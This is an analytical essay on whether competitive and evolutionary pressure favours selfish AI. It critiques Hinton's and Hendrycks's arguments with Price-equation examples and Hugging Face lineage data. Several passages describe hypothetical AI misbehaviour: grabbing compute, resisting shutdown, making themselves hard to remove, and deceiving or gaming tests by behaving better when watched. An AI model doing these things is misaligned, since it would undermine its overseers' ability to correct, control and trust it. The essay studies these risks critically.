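# Does competition push AI toward self-interest? Evolutionary pressure among AI developers and systems

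## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it for living things, but the logic does not require genes or living bodies, and writers began applying it to machines almost at once. Today the worry is about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems compete for computing power and users, and the companies and governments behind them compete for money and strategic advantage. Some researchers think this competition will affect AI much as natural selection affects organisms, favouring systems that look after themselves at people's expense.

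Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on AI, described the worry in a June 2024 television interview, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. He imagined two chatbots, one a bit more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one grabs more data centres so that it can study data on more machines and get smarter. Being smarter would presumably help it grab even more, though Hinton did not say this. The chatbots then compete, the most competitive one wins, and people end up "left in the dust".

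Where would the first trace of self-interest come from? Hinton's answer was that engineers already build in a kind of self-preservation, so that chatbots keep working when a data centre has trouble. In that sense a backup generator has self-preservation too, so a good deal of the distance to a chatbot that grabs things remains to be covered. The story also takes the following for granted:

- Chatbots can acquire compute by themselves. (*Compute* means the chips, electricity and running time that AI systems need for training and operation.)
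- Compute buys capability, and capability helps to get more compute.
- Later versions and copies inherit the self-interest.
- Nobody steps in. The owners of the data centres either fail to notice or fail to act.

The claim that more compute makes AI systems more capable is the easiest of these to accept. Hinton pointed out in the same interview that GPT-4, which is larger than GPT-3, correctly answers many questions that GPT-3 gets wrong. It is less clear whether chatbots can acquire the compute themselves. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) assumes instead that people still control computing resources and decide how much each program's descendants receive.

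Hinton's story also lacks inheritance, because its one chatbot grows without producing offspring. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class growth without clear reproduction, such as the growth of empires, as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. To be a proper case, the story would need a *lineage*, meaning a line of AI systems in which later ones take weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data, design or behaviour from earlier ones.

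Hinton had sounded less sure about the role of evolution four months earlier, in a public lecture at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports him saying that digital intelligence is immortal and does not evolve, and so should be less prone to religion and war. Yet Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, summarised the same lecture as a survival-of-the-fittest story, in which competing superintelligences (systems far smarter than any person) are culled and the one that grabs the most resources becomes the smartest. The two accounts would be consistent if Hinton meant that AI has not evolved so far but could begin to under competition, though this is a charitable guess.

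### Older versions

The English novelist Samuel Butler raised this worry in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, he proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. In his account, useful machines multiply, people come to depend on them, and more people every day spend their working lives tending them. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

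Unlike Hinton's greedy chatbot, Butler's winning machines have no avarice, ambition or ill will, and they never seize anything. They cannot reproduce without human help, although Butler guessed that people would be eager to make them able to reproduce on their own. He concluded that people should destroy every machine immediately.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a remark much closer to Hinton's in conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019. In the remark, which opens Boudry and Friederich's paper, he said that unless people program artificial general intelligence correctly, natural selection will "favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". Sutskever was describing what happens after a failure of design, while Hinton's scenario requires only a slight difference between chatbots. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection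 Favors AIs over Humans*, developed such remarks into a full-length argument.

### Who competes with whom

In his interview, Hinton discussed three kinds of competition that are easy to confuse. Chatbots compete for data centres. Companies compete for profits, and he described a race between Microsoft, Google and possibly Amazon, Nvidia and Meta in which the rest would keep going if any one of them pulled out. States compete for a lead in AI, but Hinton was more hopeful about them because no country wants a superintelligence to take over, and that shared interest should push them to coordinate.

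Competition among AI systems, companies and states affects an AI system's traits in different ways. If AI systems compete directly for compute, a trait that helps them win it can spread without anyone choosing it. If companies compete, the rivalry affects AI systems only through people's decisions, such as which product a customer buys or which model a manager develops further. States have a less direct effect, since they mostly act by funding, ordering from or restraining companies. Evidence that companies are racing is therefore not enough to show that selfish AI systems are spreading without further evidence connecting the two.

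Hinton's more recent version of the worry focuses on AI companies. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk in New York in which he traced human tribalism to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps, and compared the race between AI companies to that competition. He said that somebody with stock options who wants to reach a trillion dollars quickly builds one huge computer and gets on with it, whereas somebody interested in the future of humanity might place lots of bets in the hope of developing better beings. He expected the race to produce beings that "aren't nice" to people.

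This version of the worry is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require a chatbot to seize a data centre, but it also establishes less. Hinton complains that everybody is going for intelligence and hardly anybody is working on whether AI cares about people. But neglecting a trait is different from selecting against it. If companies ignore kindness, it may drift, or it may rise or fall along with whatever they do reward. Competition selects against kindness only if kindness is a disadvantage.

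That cost, here called the *safety cost*, is the speed, money or performance that a developer or system gives up to be safe or helpful to people. For example, Hinton said in 2024 that companies should devote 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control. He doubted that firms would choose this over profit on their own, but thought they might not object if all of them had to do it, because it would be equally difficult for everyone. Even a large safety cost gives no competitor an advantage if it falls equally on all of them.

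### Behaviour, motive and a rival explanation

"Selfish" can describe what a system does or what it wants. *Selfish behaviour* is behaviour that spreads a system or its lineage and leaves others worse off, whatever the system intends. A *self-interested motive* is a goal, held by the system itself, of surviving, growing or gaining resources. A computer virus behaves selfishly without wanting anything. Conversely, an AI system that badly wants to survive might serve people well for as long as doing so keeps it running. Butler's machines have no selfish motive and come to dominate by being useful.

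The distinction helps answer an objection that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised within days of Hinton's New York talk. Marcus denied that anyone is creating beings. He wrote that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that learns to predict the language of actual beings, and that nobody can infer from human-sounding output that a model experiences anything. Lichtenberg comments that if Hinton is wrong about beings, much of the urgency goes away. That conclusion seems hasty. Marcus's point, if correct, counts against motives in the rich human sense, with feelings behind them. It doesn't make selfish behaviour any less likely, because a program that gets more copies of itself into circulation becomes more common whether or not it experiences anything.

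AI could also become selfish without evolution. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents will seek them whatever their goals. An AI system that wants only to prove theorems has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prove theorems while off, and a reason to want more chips. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation unless somebody explicitly builds them otherwise. Boudry and Friederich then set this argument aside as separate from natural selection.

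It is right to separate instrumental convergence from selection, because they require different conditions. Instrumental convergence requires an agent with a goal and enough foresight to plan. It doesn't require rivals or successive generations, so it would apply even to the only AI system in the world. Selection requires a population whose members leave different numbers of successors, and it works even on things without foresight, such as bacteria. The two also need different remedies. Ending all competition between AI systems would remove the selection among them, but a theorem-proving AI would still have the same reasons to acquire chips.

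Hinton's thought experiment combines instrumental reasoning with selection. The chatbot grabs data centres because it knows they will make it smarter, which is instrumental reasoning. Selection acts only afterwards, when that chatbot outcompetes one that grabs less. The thought experiment therefore assumes self-interest at the outset and explains how it might grow. The claim that selection produces self-interest in the first place needs further argument. It is therefore useful to separate three questions: whether selection acts on AI systems, which behaviour it favours, and whether it shapes what they want.

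### What natural selection requires

The usual test for natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. *Lewontin's conditions* are variation (members of a population differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others) and differences in fitness (some variants leave more offspring than others). Together, these conditions are enough for natural selection to occur.

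According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection required that fitness itself be heritable, but by 1978 he required only heritable variation in traits. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why the later wording is better. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage by then. Similarly, a trait in AI can become common under one set of market conditions and persist after those conditions end.

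The list does not require exact copies. It is enough, other things being equal, that parent and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. Variation need not be random either, so selection can still occur when engineers plan their changes to AI systems. Godfrey-Smith adds that biologists attach no theoretical importance to the distinction between natural and artificial selection. A breeder's choice can be part of the environment, as the weather is.

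Here, the *fitness* of an AI system or lineage means the rate at which copies, running instances and imitations of it appear, compared with its rivals. The definition uses a rate because the number of offspring per individual doesn't always determine which type spreads. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual of two types splits into exactly two offspring, but one type splits faster and takes over. A *selection pressure* is any feature of the environment that makes systems with one trait spread faster than systems without it.

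A population can meet all three conditions without changing. Godfrey-Smith gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which twelve individuals differ in wealth. The wealthier ones have more children on average, and children resemble their parents fairly closely in wealth (the heritability is 0.74). But some children end up a little poorer than their parents, which exactly offsets the effect of the wealthy having more children. The second generation therefore has the same distribution of wealth as the first.

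An equation that the theorist George Price published in the early 1970s keeps the two forces apart. Let *z* be the amount of some trait that an individual has, and let *w* be its relative fitness, meaning its fitness divided by the population's average. Then the change in the average of the trait over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The first term is the part due to selection. It is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent leaves. It covers any change to the trait in transmission.

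For the derivation, let *q* be a type's share of the present population, *q′* the share of the next generation that descends from it, *z* its trait value, and *z′* the average trait value among those descendants. The total change in the average trait value is the sum of *q′z′* over all types minus the sum of *qz*. Adding and subtracting the sum of *q′z* splits this change into two sums over types, one of (*q′* − *q*)*z* and the other of *q′*(*z′* − *z*). Since *q′* is *q* multiplied by relative fitness, the first sum is the covariance and the second is the weighted average.

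None of this depends on biology. Price wrote that his mathematics applies to selection in general, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, defends it as an exact restatement of total change that holds for any two populations linked by descent. Critics have called it a tautology for the same reason. Frank agrees that it is one but doesn't consider that a flaw, since much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in two ways. He also grants that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through many generations. Doing so requires added assumptions about how fitness and inheritance behave, and the conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

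### A worked example

Suppose half of all AI systems grab compute whenever they can, and the other half do not. If we score the trait as 1 for grabbers and 0 for the others, its average is the grabbers' share of the population. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes this approach as a common application. Suppose also that grabbers have a fitness of 1.2 and the others 1.0. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

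Average fitness is 1.1, so the relative fitnesses are 1.2/1.1 = 1.09 for grabbers and 1.0/1.1 = 0.91 for the rest. The covariance is 0.045. If every copy inherits its parent's trait, the transmission term is zero, so the grabbers' share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. If the fitnesses stay constant, the ratio of grabbers to the rest grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations, the ratio is 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2 to 1, and grabbers make up roughly 86% of the population.

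The result changes if developers also retrain their systems, and retraining removes the trait from 10% of the grabbers' copies in every generation. Selection still adds 4.5 percentage points, which raises the grabbers' share from 50% to 54.5%. Retraining then removes a tenth of that share, or about 5.5 points, leaving 49.1%.

The grabbers' share keeps falling, more and more slowly, and settles at 40%. After retraining, the number of grabbers multiplies by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per generation. The whole population multiplies by its average fitness, which is 1 plus 0.2 times the grabbers' share. These growth rates are equal when the share is 40%. At that point, selection adds 4.4 percentage points each generation and retraining removes the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of outcome as a balance between selective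 improvement and transmission decay.

So a trait can be selected for without spreading. At 40% the share stays the same from year to year, and an observer who looked only at the trend would conclude that no selection was taking place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that a population in this state is still undergoing natural selection. This matters in practice because the share starts climbing as soon as the retraining stops.

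The starting share of grabbers matters too. With the same fitnesses and retraining, a population that starts with 10% grabbers has 10.6% after one generation, and the share keeps rising towards 40%. The same retraining would therefore look like a success in one population and a failure in the other. To eliminate the trait, developers would have to remove it from more than one in six grabber copies, because removing it from exactly one in six only cancels the grabbers' advantage (1.2 × 5/6 = 1).

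All this assumed that grabbing compute increases fitness. If data centre operators shut grabbers down often enough to cut their fitness to 0.8, the covariance turns negative, and the grabbers' share drops from 50% to 44.4% in one generation and to under 10% in ten. Lewontin's conditions still hold, but selection now works against the selfish behaviour.

In practice, the sign of the covariance depends a great deal on who controls the copying. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. Others call this domestication. In their *ecosystem scenario*, AI systems multiply in an open environment without that control, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. Hinton's two chatbots are in an ecosystem scenario, while the AI systems in Harris's model are in a breeder scenario.

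But even a breeder cannot select directly for honesty or goodwill, because nobody can measure those traits themselves. Breeders use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or user approval. If a system that secretly takes extra compute scores better on the test, its breeders may unintentionally push its fitness back above 1.

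## How does the argument from competition to selfish AI run?

Hendrycks, who wrote his 2023 paper as director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks competition leaves the breeders of AI much less choice than they seem to have. He rests his case on two claims: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. With the supporting steps written in, the argument runs as follows:

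1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Companies and states compete so hard that selection may settle which AI systems become influential, whatever anyone intends.
3. Selection tends to produce selfish behaviour unless something makes cooperation pay.
4. The things that made cooperation pay among animals and people will not work between advanced AI systems and people.
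5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks writes in the paper that selection "may" dominate, while he opens his lecture slides on the same argument by claiming that it "will". The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it supports only the conclusion that the most influential AI systems may turn out to be selfish.

### Why selection might dominate

Hendrycks illustrates the claim about dominance with an invented story. A company's AI writes targeted advertisements from detailed instructions, and people check its work. After a year without trouble, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and asks for another campaign without giving detailed instructions. The AI does such open-ended tasks better if it can access bank accounts, direct other AIs, and hire and fire. Companies that withhold these powers lose to competitors that grant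 them. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people have little say in what those are like.

He contrasts this with a story he finds far too optimistic, in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival. The laboratory's intentions would then shape AI, so his argument depends on there being several competing developers. He expects selection to be stronger the faster AI systems change, the more they differ and the harder they compete.

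He also draws on the history of chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched over 200 million moves per second using explicit rules that people could inspect. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it became far stronger and far harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but weak evidence about selfishness in any ordinary sense, because a chess program can be opaque without pursuing its own interests.

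Hendrycks argues that although people choose which systems to copy, competition dictates most of these choices, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes people as having only "nominal influence" over which AIs succeed.

But if a manager picking the best-selling chatbot counts as natural selection, biology becomes a poor guide to what selection will favour. Hendrycks's examples of evolved selfishness include lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young, but these behaviours evolved without anyone trying to breed gentler animals. Boudry and Friederich accuse him of conflating different definitions of natural selection.

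Hendrycks thinks anyone who dismisses natural selection as negligible must show either that it will not occur or that it will be weak. This leaves out the possibility that selection is strong and favours systems that treat people well.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that increases the propagation of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless behaves selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative also behaves selfishly if people then object to deleting it, as does an AI that helps engineers build better-performing systems that happen to be harder to interpret.

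The power loom would also count as selfish by this standard, since it spread while hand weavers lost their work. Hendrycks would probably answer that a loom is not an agent. He grants that many things evolve without endangering people, and he argues that the danger comes from selfishness combined with the ability to act flexibly and independently.

Still, the argument relies heavily on a broad definition of selfishness. If an AI is selfish when it takes over a job, then "the most influential AIs will be selfish" comes close to meaning that companies will use AI widely and some people will lose by it. One can believe that without an evolutionary argument. The more alarming conclusion is that AIs will deceive people, accumulate power and resist shutdown. An AI that takes over a payroll department need not do any of these things, and it may shut down as soon as its owner tells it to. The claim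 that competition will produce deceptive AIs that resist shutdown therefore needs separate evidence, beyond evidence that AI will take over jobs.

Hendrycks also moves from claims about behaviour to claims about motive. Early in the paper he restates his conclusion as the claim that the most influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". His definition of selfishness leaves out intent, so it cannot establish this.

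Hendrycks is more careful in the appendix, where he separates selfishness from seeking power and from self-preservation. An agent that hoards resources may pass on less of its information than one that spends them on offspring. An agent may also spread its information best by dying for its relatives, as a worker bee does when it stings an intruder. Hendrycks calls the bee altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information. He likewise calls AI systems selfish if they are kind to each other but not to people.

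### The advantage of weak constraints

The paper's main mechanism concerns the rules companies attach to an AI agent's goals. Suppose one company tells its agent "never break the law" and a less responsible one says "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit crimes it expects to hide. It may rarely do so, but when a profitable crime is easy to hide, it will do better than the first agent. Its owner then prospers, and other companies copy it.

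How far this goes depends on enforcement. Let *g* be the gain from an offence, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. On average the offence pays if

g > pF

In an invented example where an offence brings a gain of 100 and detection brings a penalty of 500, breaking the law is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. At 10%, the loose agent gains an average of 50 per offence. At 30%, it would lose an average of 50, but it can obey the law instead and do as well as the strict agent. Stiffer penalties can therefore remove the advantage of weak constraints, but they cannot turn it into a disadvantage for an agent that always judges the odds correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the advantage depends on enforcement, since they expect loose agents to break the law if detection is unlikely or the fines are too small.

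Real agents misjudge the odds, which is one way the advantage can reverse. An agent that puts the chance of detection at 10% when it is really 30% loses an average of 50 per offence, while a strict agent cannot make that mistake.

Punishment can also fall on a whole lineage. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each commit one offence, each with an independent 1% risk of detection. The chance that all of them escape detection is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the developer withdraws the model after a single discovery, offences that are each unlikely to be detected will almost certainly ruin the lineage. The lineage survives if the authorities only fine one customer.

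The most important exception to the claim that extra options always help is when other people treat an agent differently for having them. A bank would pay more for an agent that never steals than for one that steals whenever it is safe, so the second agent loses the contract before it has done anything wrong. A good reputation has the same value in any business that depends on trust. To get around this, the second agent has to pass for one that never steals.

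Hendrycks thinks it often will. He compares such an agent to Volkswagen's cars, whose software changed how the engine ran during emissions tests so that the cars polluted less than they did on the road. An AI that can tell when people are testing it could likewise behave better during tests than in use. The example is somewhat reassuring because the cheating was discovered, though nobody knows how many other schemes have gone undetected.

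Hendrycks, drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, adds that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because people with those inclinations behave well when they might get caught. He calls this "smart restraint". Punishment can thus suppress selfish behaviour while the disposition survives, and the behaviour can return if enforcement fails. But a disposition that never shows in behaviour brings no advantage, so selection does nothing to preserve it while enforcement holds, and retraining might gradually remove it.

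### The traits he expects to recur

Eyes and camouflage evolved independently in many branches of life because they help in many environments. Hendrycks speculates about which traits might recur among AI systems for similar reasons. The first trait he lists, usefulness, is mostly good, but the others are more worrying.

*Appearing useful.* Developers reward AI systems for answers that people believe to be true. When people are mistaken, this rewards a system for repeating their mistake, so a system that flatters its users can do better than one that corrects them. The advantage should be largest where users cannot check the answers. Flattery won't help much when a system writes a program and the user runs it and sees it crash.

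Hendrycks's slides distinguish several levels of deception. Camouflage is fixed and needs no thought. A mockingbird may learn by trial and error to feign an injury that draws predators away from its young, and a chimp may mislead other chimps about food because it understands what they will believe. So an AI could deceive people without modelling their beliefs. Self-deception is a further level, which the biologist Robert Trivers thinks evolved because people hide the truth from others better if they have hidden it from themselves. An AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass a perfect lie detector.

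*Power-seeking.* An agent with more money and influence can achieve more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it and recommend it. That reason lasts only while the owner gains more than the agent costs. An agent that quietly runs up a large computing bill gives its owner a reason to replace it.

Hendrycks argues that competition can favor AIs that are hard to remove. He imagines two AIs, one simple to deactivate and the other built into a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, which leaves the other to spread. An AI could make itself hard to remove by getting people to depend on it, or by arguing that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable.

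Even if some buyers are wary of systems that are hard to remove, those systems may still end up with more users, because the number of firms using a system depends on how long they keep it as well as how many adopt it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 firms a year adopt a system that is easy to remove and keep it for two years, so that about 200 have it at any one time. Only 60 firms a year adopt a rival that is hard to remove, but they keep it for five years, so about 300 have it. The rival would fall behind only if its reputation cut adoptions below 40 a year.

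One of Hendrycks's own examples counts against this argument, because being hard to remove did not save a product that had stopped being useful. He uses web browsers to show that evolution can occur outside biology, and he notes that Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer. People abandoned it anyway when it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. However, a persuasive AI could argue for its own continued use, which Internet Explorer could not do.

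### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Evolution has produced plenty of altruism, which in biology means helping others to reproduce at some cost to one's own reproduction. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed. In some bacteria that grow in chains, roughly every tenth cell kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the mechanisms that usually produce altruism would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and exclude people.

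Direct reciprocity is helping someone who is likely to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity is helping in order to earn a reputation that brings help from others. Hendrycks thinks both might work while AI systems are about as capable as people, but that once the systems are far more capable, people will have little to offer in return, much as ravens have little to offer people. In his slides, he adds that the gains from trading with people also shrink as AI systems advance.

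Economists' standard reply is that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because the abler side gains by concentrating on what it does best. But this assumes that the abler side cannot take what the other owns, and that dealing with the weaker side takes little time or effort. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI systems to think at least hundreds of times faster than people, so that consulting people would only slow them down.

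Reputation is unlikely to protect people, even indirectly. It could do so if AI systems that cheat people became risky partners for other AI systems, but those other systems may see no threat to themselves, just as a farmer's neighbours don't trust him any less because he slaughters cattle.

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964:

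rb > c

Here *r* is the relatedness of two individuals, *b* the benefit to the one who receives help and *c* the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene for helping can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks gets the inequality backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness. Taken literally, his version would make altruism easiest between strangers. The correct rule supports his conclusion, since relatedness between people and AI systems is close to zero. But two copies of the same model have a relatedness of about one, so selection could favour their helping each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

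Kin selection works only if helping a relative spreads the trait that caused the help. Language models learn from human writing, so one could argue that they inherit something from people, and Hendrycks himself treats imitation as a form of inheritance. But helping a person does not produce more helpful AIs unless she then uses the AI more or recommends it, which is reciprocity rather than kinship.

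Group selection favours traits that help a group beat other groups, even if those traits harm individuals. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks replies that groups of AI systems would do better without people once people add nothing, and that group selection makes rivalry between groups fiercer. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops without mercy.

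At present, though, the competing groups are companies and states made up of people, AI systems and rules. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to selection at several levels of an organisation at once, and proposes that the rules governing shared institutions can also evolve to restrain AI. The framework is theoretical, so it explains how selection between firms could favour restraint without showing that it does.

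The last route is moral reasoning, since more intelligent AI systems may also be more moral. Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems act on them. He doubts that anyone should rely on all three. An AI that tried to maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to lie to people or kill them but still care little about their welfare.

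This is a good reason not to rely entirely on moral progress in machines. But it shows only that morality might fail to restrain AI systems, and the argument works only if that failure is likely. Hendrycks is more hopeful about training incentives, an artificial conscience and institutions, which he proposes as remedies.

His objections to reciprocity, commerce and group selection all depend on people having nothing left to offer. People now own the chips and pay for the electricity, so they have a great deal to offer. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people would at first select cooperative AIs, but expect this to end once AI systems run most processes and deal mainly with one another. The argument is therefore strongest after people have lost control of copying, and it relies on gradual delegation to explain how they lose it.

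### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen replied within weeks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He complained that Hendrycks offered a string of verbal arguments where a formal model would have been very useful. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and Hendrycks, by Cowen's account, put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen also disliked Hendrycks's examples of badly designed incentives. In one, a dog in Paris supposedly pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them. In another, a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi led people to breed them, a story Cowen thought was probably false.

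The complaint about models is fair, because whether weak constraints win depends on the odds of detection, the size of penalties and the reactions of customers, and a verbal argument cannot settle their combined effect. Formal models followed, including Harris's. Hendrycks has kept his conclusion, and AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of his 2024 textbook, still treats "selfish" AI systems as what to expect by default.

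One of the two things Cowen asked for in any model was the kind of contract economists study when a principal hires an agent whose effort is hard to observe. If the agent is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average outcome), the principal can in theory get ideal work from it by letting it bear all the gains and losses. A risk-averse agent will shirk somewhat but often still do a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would select against shirking.

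However, the ideal contract would first require people to let AI systems hold property, because an agent that owns nothing cannot bear losses. That would give the systems resources of their own, which is a concern if they might seek power.

Cowen also appealed to customer choice. He argued that, at least in the early days, people will use and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since he would not hire one himself. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this with the example of social media algorithms. Platforms with addictive formats outcompete the rest because users reward whatever holds their attention, which shows that a product can please people in the moment and still harm them.

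Even customers who choose wisely protect mainly themselves. A trader may want an agent that is scrupulous with her money and ruthless with everyone else's. Her choice would select against an agent that cheats her and in favour of one that cheats strangers without getting caught. Cowen raised part of this problem when he wondered whether some people would opt for ruthlessness and whether finance bots might be the ones to end the world. If most of the harm from weak constraints falls on people other than the customer, customer choice will not reverse the advantage those weak constraints give. Penalties and reputation among everyone else would have to do so.

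## Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

Weak constraints can spread over successive generations only if successful AI systems leave successors that resemble them. Hendrycks thinks they plainly do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more cautious. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warn that AI systems meeting every criterion for Darwinian evolution may soon appear, which implies that none exists yet. To judge between these views, we first have to decide what counts as a member of the population.

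### What is being selected?

At least five things in AI could count as the individual that natural selection acts on, whereas in animals the individual is usually obvious. Each candidate has its own kind of variation, inheritance and success.

| Unit | How members differ | What passes on | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Task, conversation, random choices | Usually nothing, unless it leaves notes or its output becomes training data | Staying switched on |
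| Set of weights | Training | Every number, exactly | More copies in use |
| Model family | Base model and later changes to it | Weights, as altered by further training | More descendants |
| Training recipe | Data, design, methods | The recipe, though each new model's weights start afresh | More models made with it |
| Agent's instructions and code | Prompts, tools, ways of working | Text and code, which may run on a different model | More copies and adaptations |

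Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked before, and Hendrycks counts this as inheritance too. Suppose a company switches off a million running copies of one model and replaces them with a new model trained from scratch on similar data with similar methods. The old weights are no longer in service, but the training recipe has done well, since the company used it again.

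Which behaviour counts as selfish also depends on the unit of selection. A running copy that resists shutdown may last a little longer, but if its developers notice and abandon the training recipe, the resistance ends its lineage. A model that shuts down without resisting may spread further because customers find it easy to manage.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat the lineage as the thing that evolves and the running copies as its members. The copies share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can affect them all at once. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If those agents all share the same weights, they have almost no heritable differences, so selection among them can produce very little change.

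Selection would then act mainly between lineages, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced ones. In small populations, chance events can easily outweigh slight advantages. A lawsuit or a failed funding round could end a lineage regardless of its traits, so selection would reliably favour a trait only if the trait had a fairly large effect on success.

### Do related models resemble each other?

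The largest body of evidence on resemblance comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees from the public records of 1.86 million models. A model's parent is the model it was adapted from, for example by fine-tuning (a little more training for some purpose). One tree begins with a model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. Other lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

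Laufer and colleagues treated each model's record, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They compared the word counts of related models' records, giving rarer words more weight and using only fine-tuned models. Relatives were considerably more alike than pairs picked at random, and models in the same family were generally less alike the more distantly they were related. This similarity between relatives is enough to meet Godfrey-Smith's test for inheritance.

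However, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which would be odd if the changes were random. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share about 81. If every child instead changes the same ten traits in the same way, siblings share all 100 traits but still share 90 with the parent. Fine-tuning on Hugging Face therefore seems to change a model's children in similar ways.

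Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child model pairs, and 84% of the changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Some developers loosened the terms even where the parent's licence may have forbidden it. Fine-tuned models also tended to list fewer languages and shifted strongly towards English, and derivative models had documentation about half as long as their parents'.

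Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain these trends. They may be right, but the trends are not evidence of selection. When a child model has a looser licence than its parent, the difference adds to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection would require models with looser licences to have more children, and comparing parents with their children cannot show whether they do.

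Sibling models may also resemble each other partly because the same software wrote their documentation. Many developers use the same software packages, which fill in documentation automatically, and about 30% of derivative models have documentation containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

A more serious limitation is that Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models, not their weights or behaviour. A model's licence, for example, can't be used to determine whether the model deceives its users. The study shows that AI models have family trees and that related models share recorded features, but experiments are needed to show that behaviour is heritable.

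### Inheritance through a teacher's output

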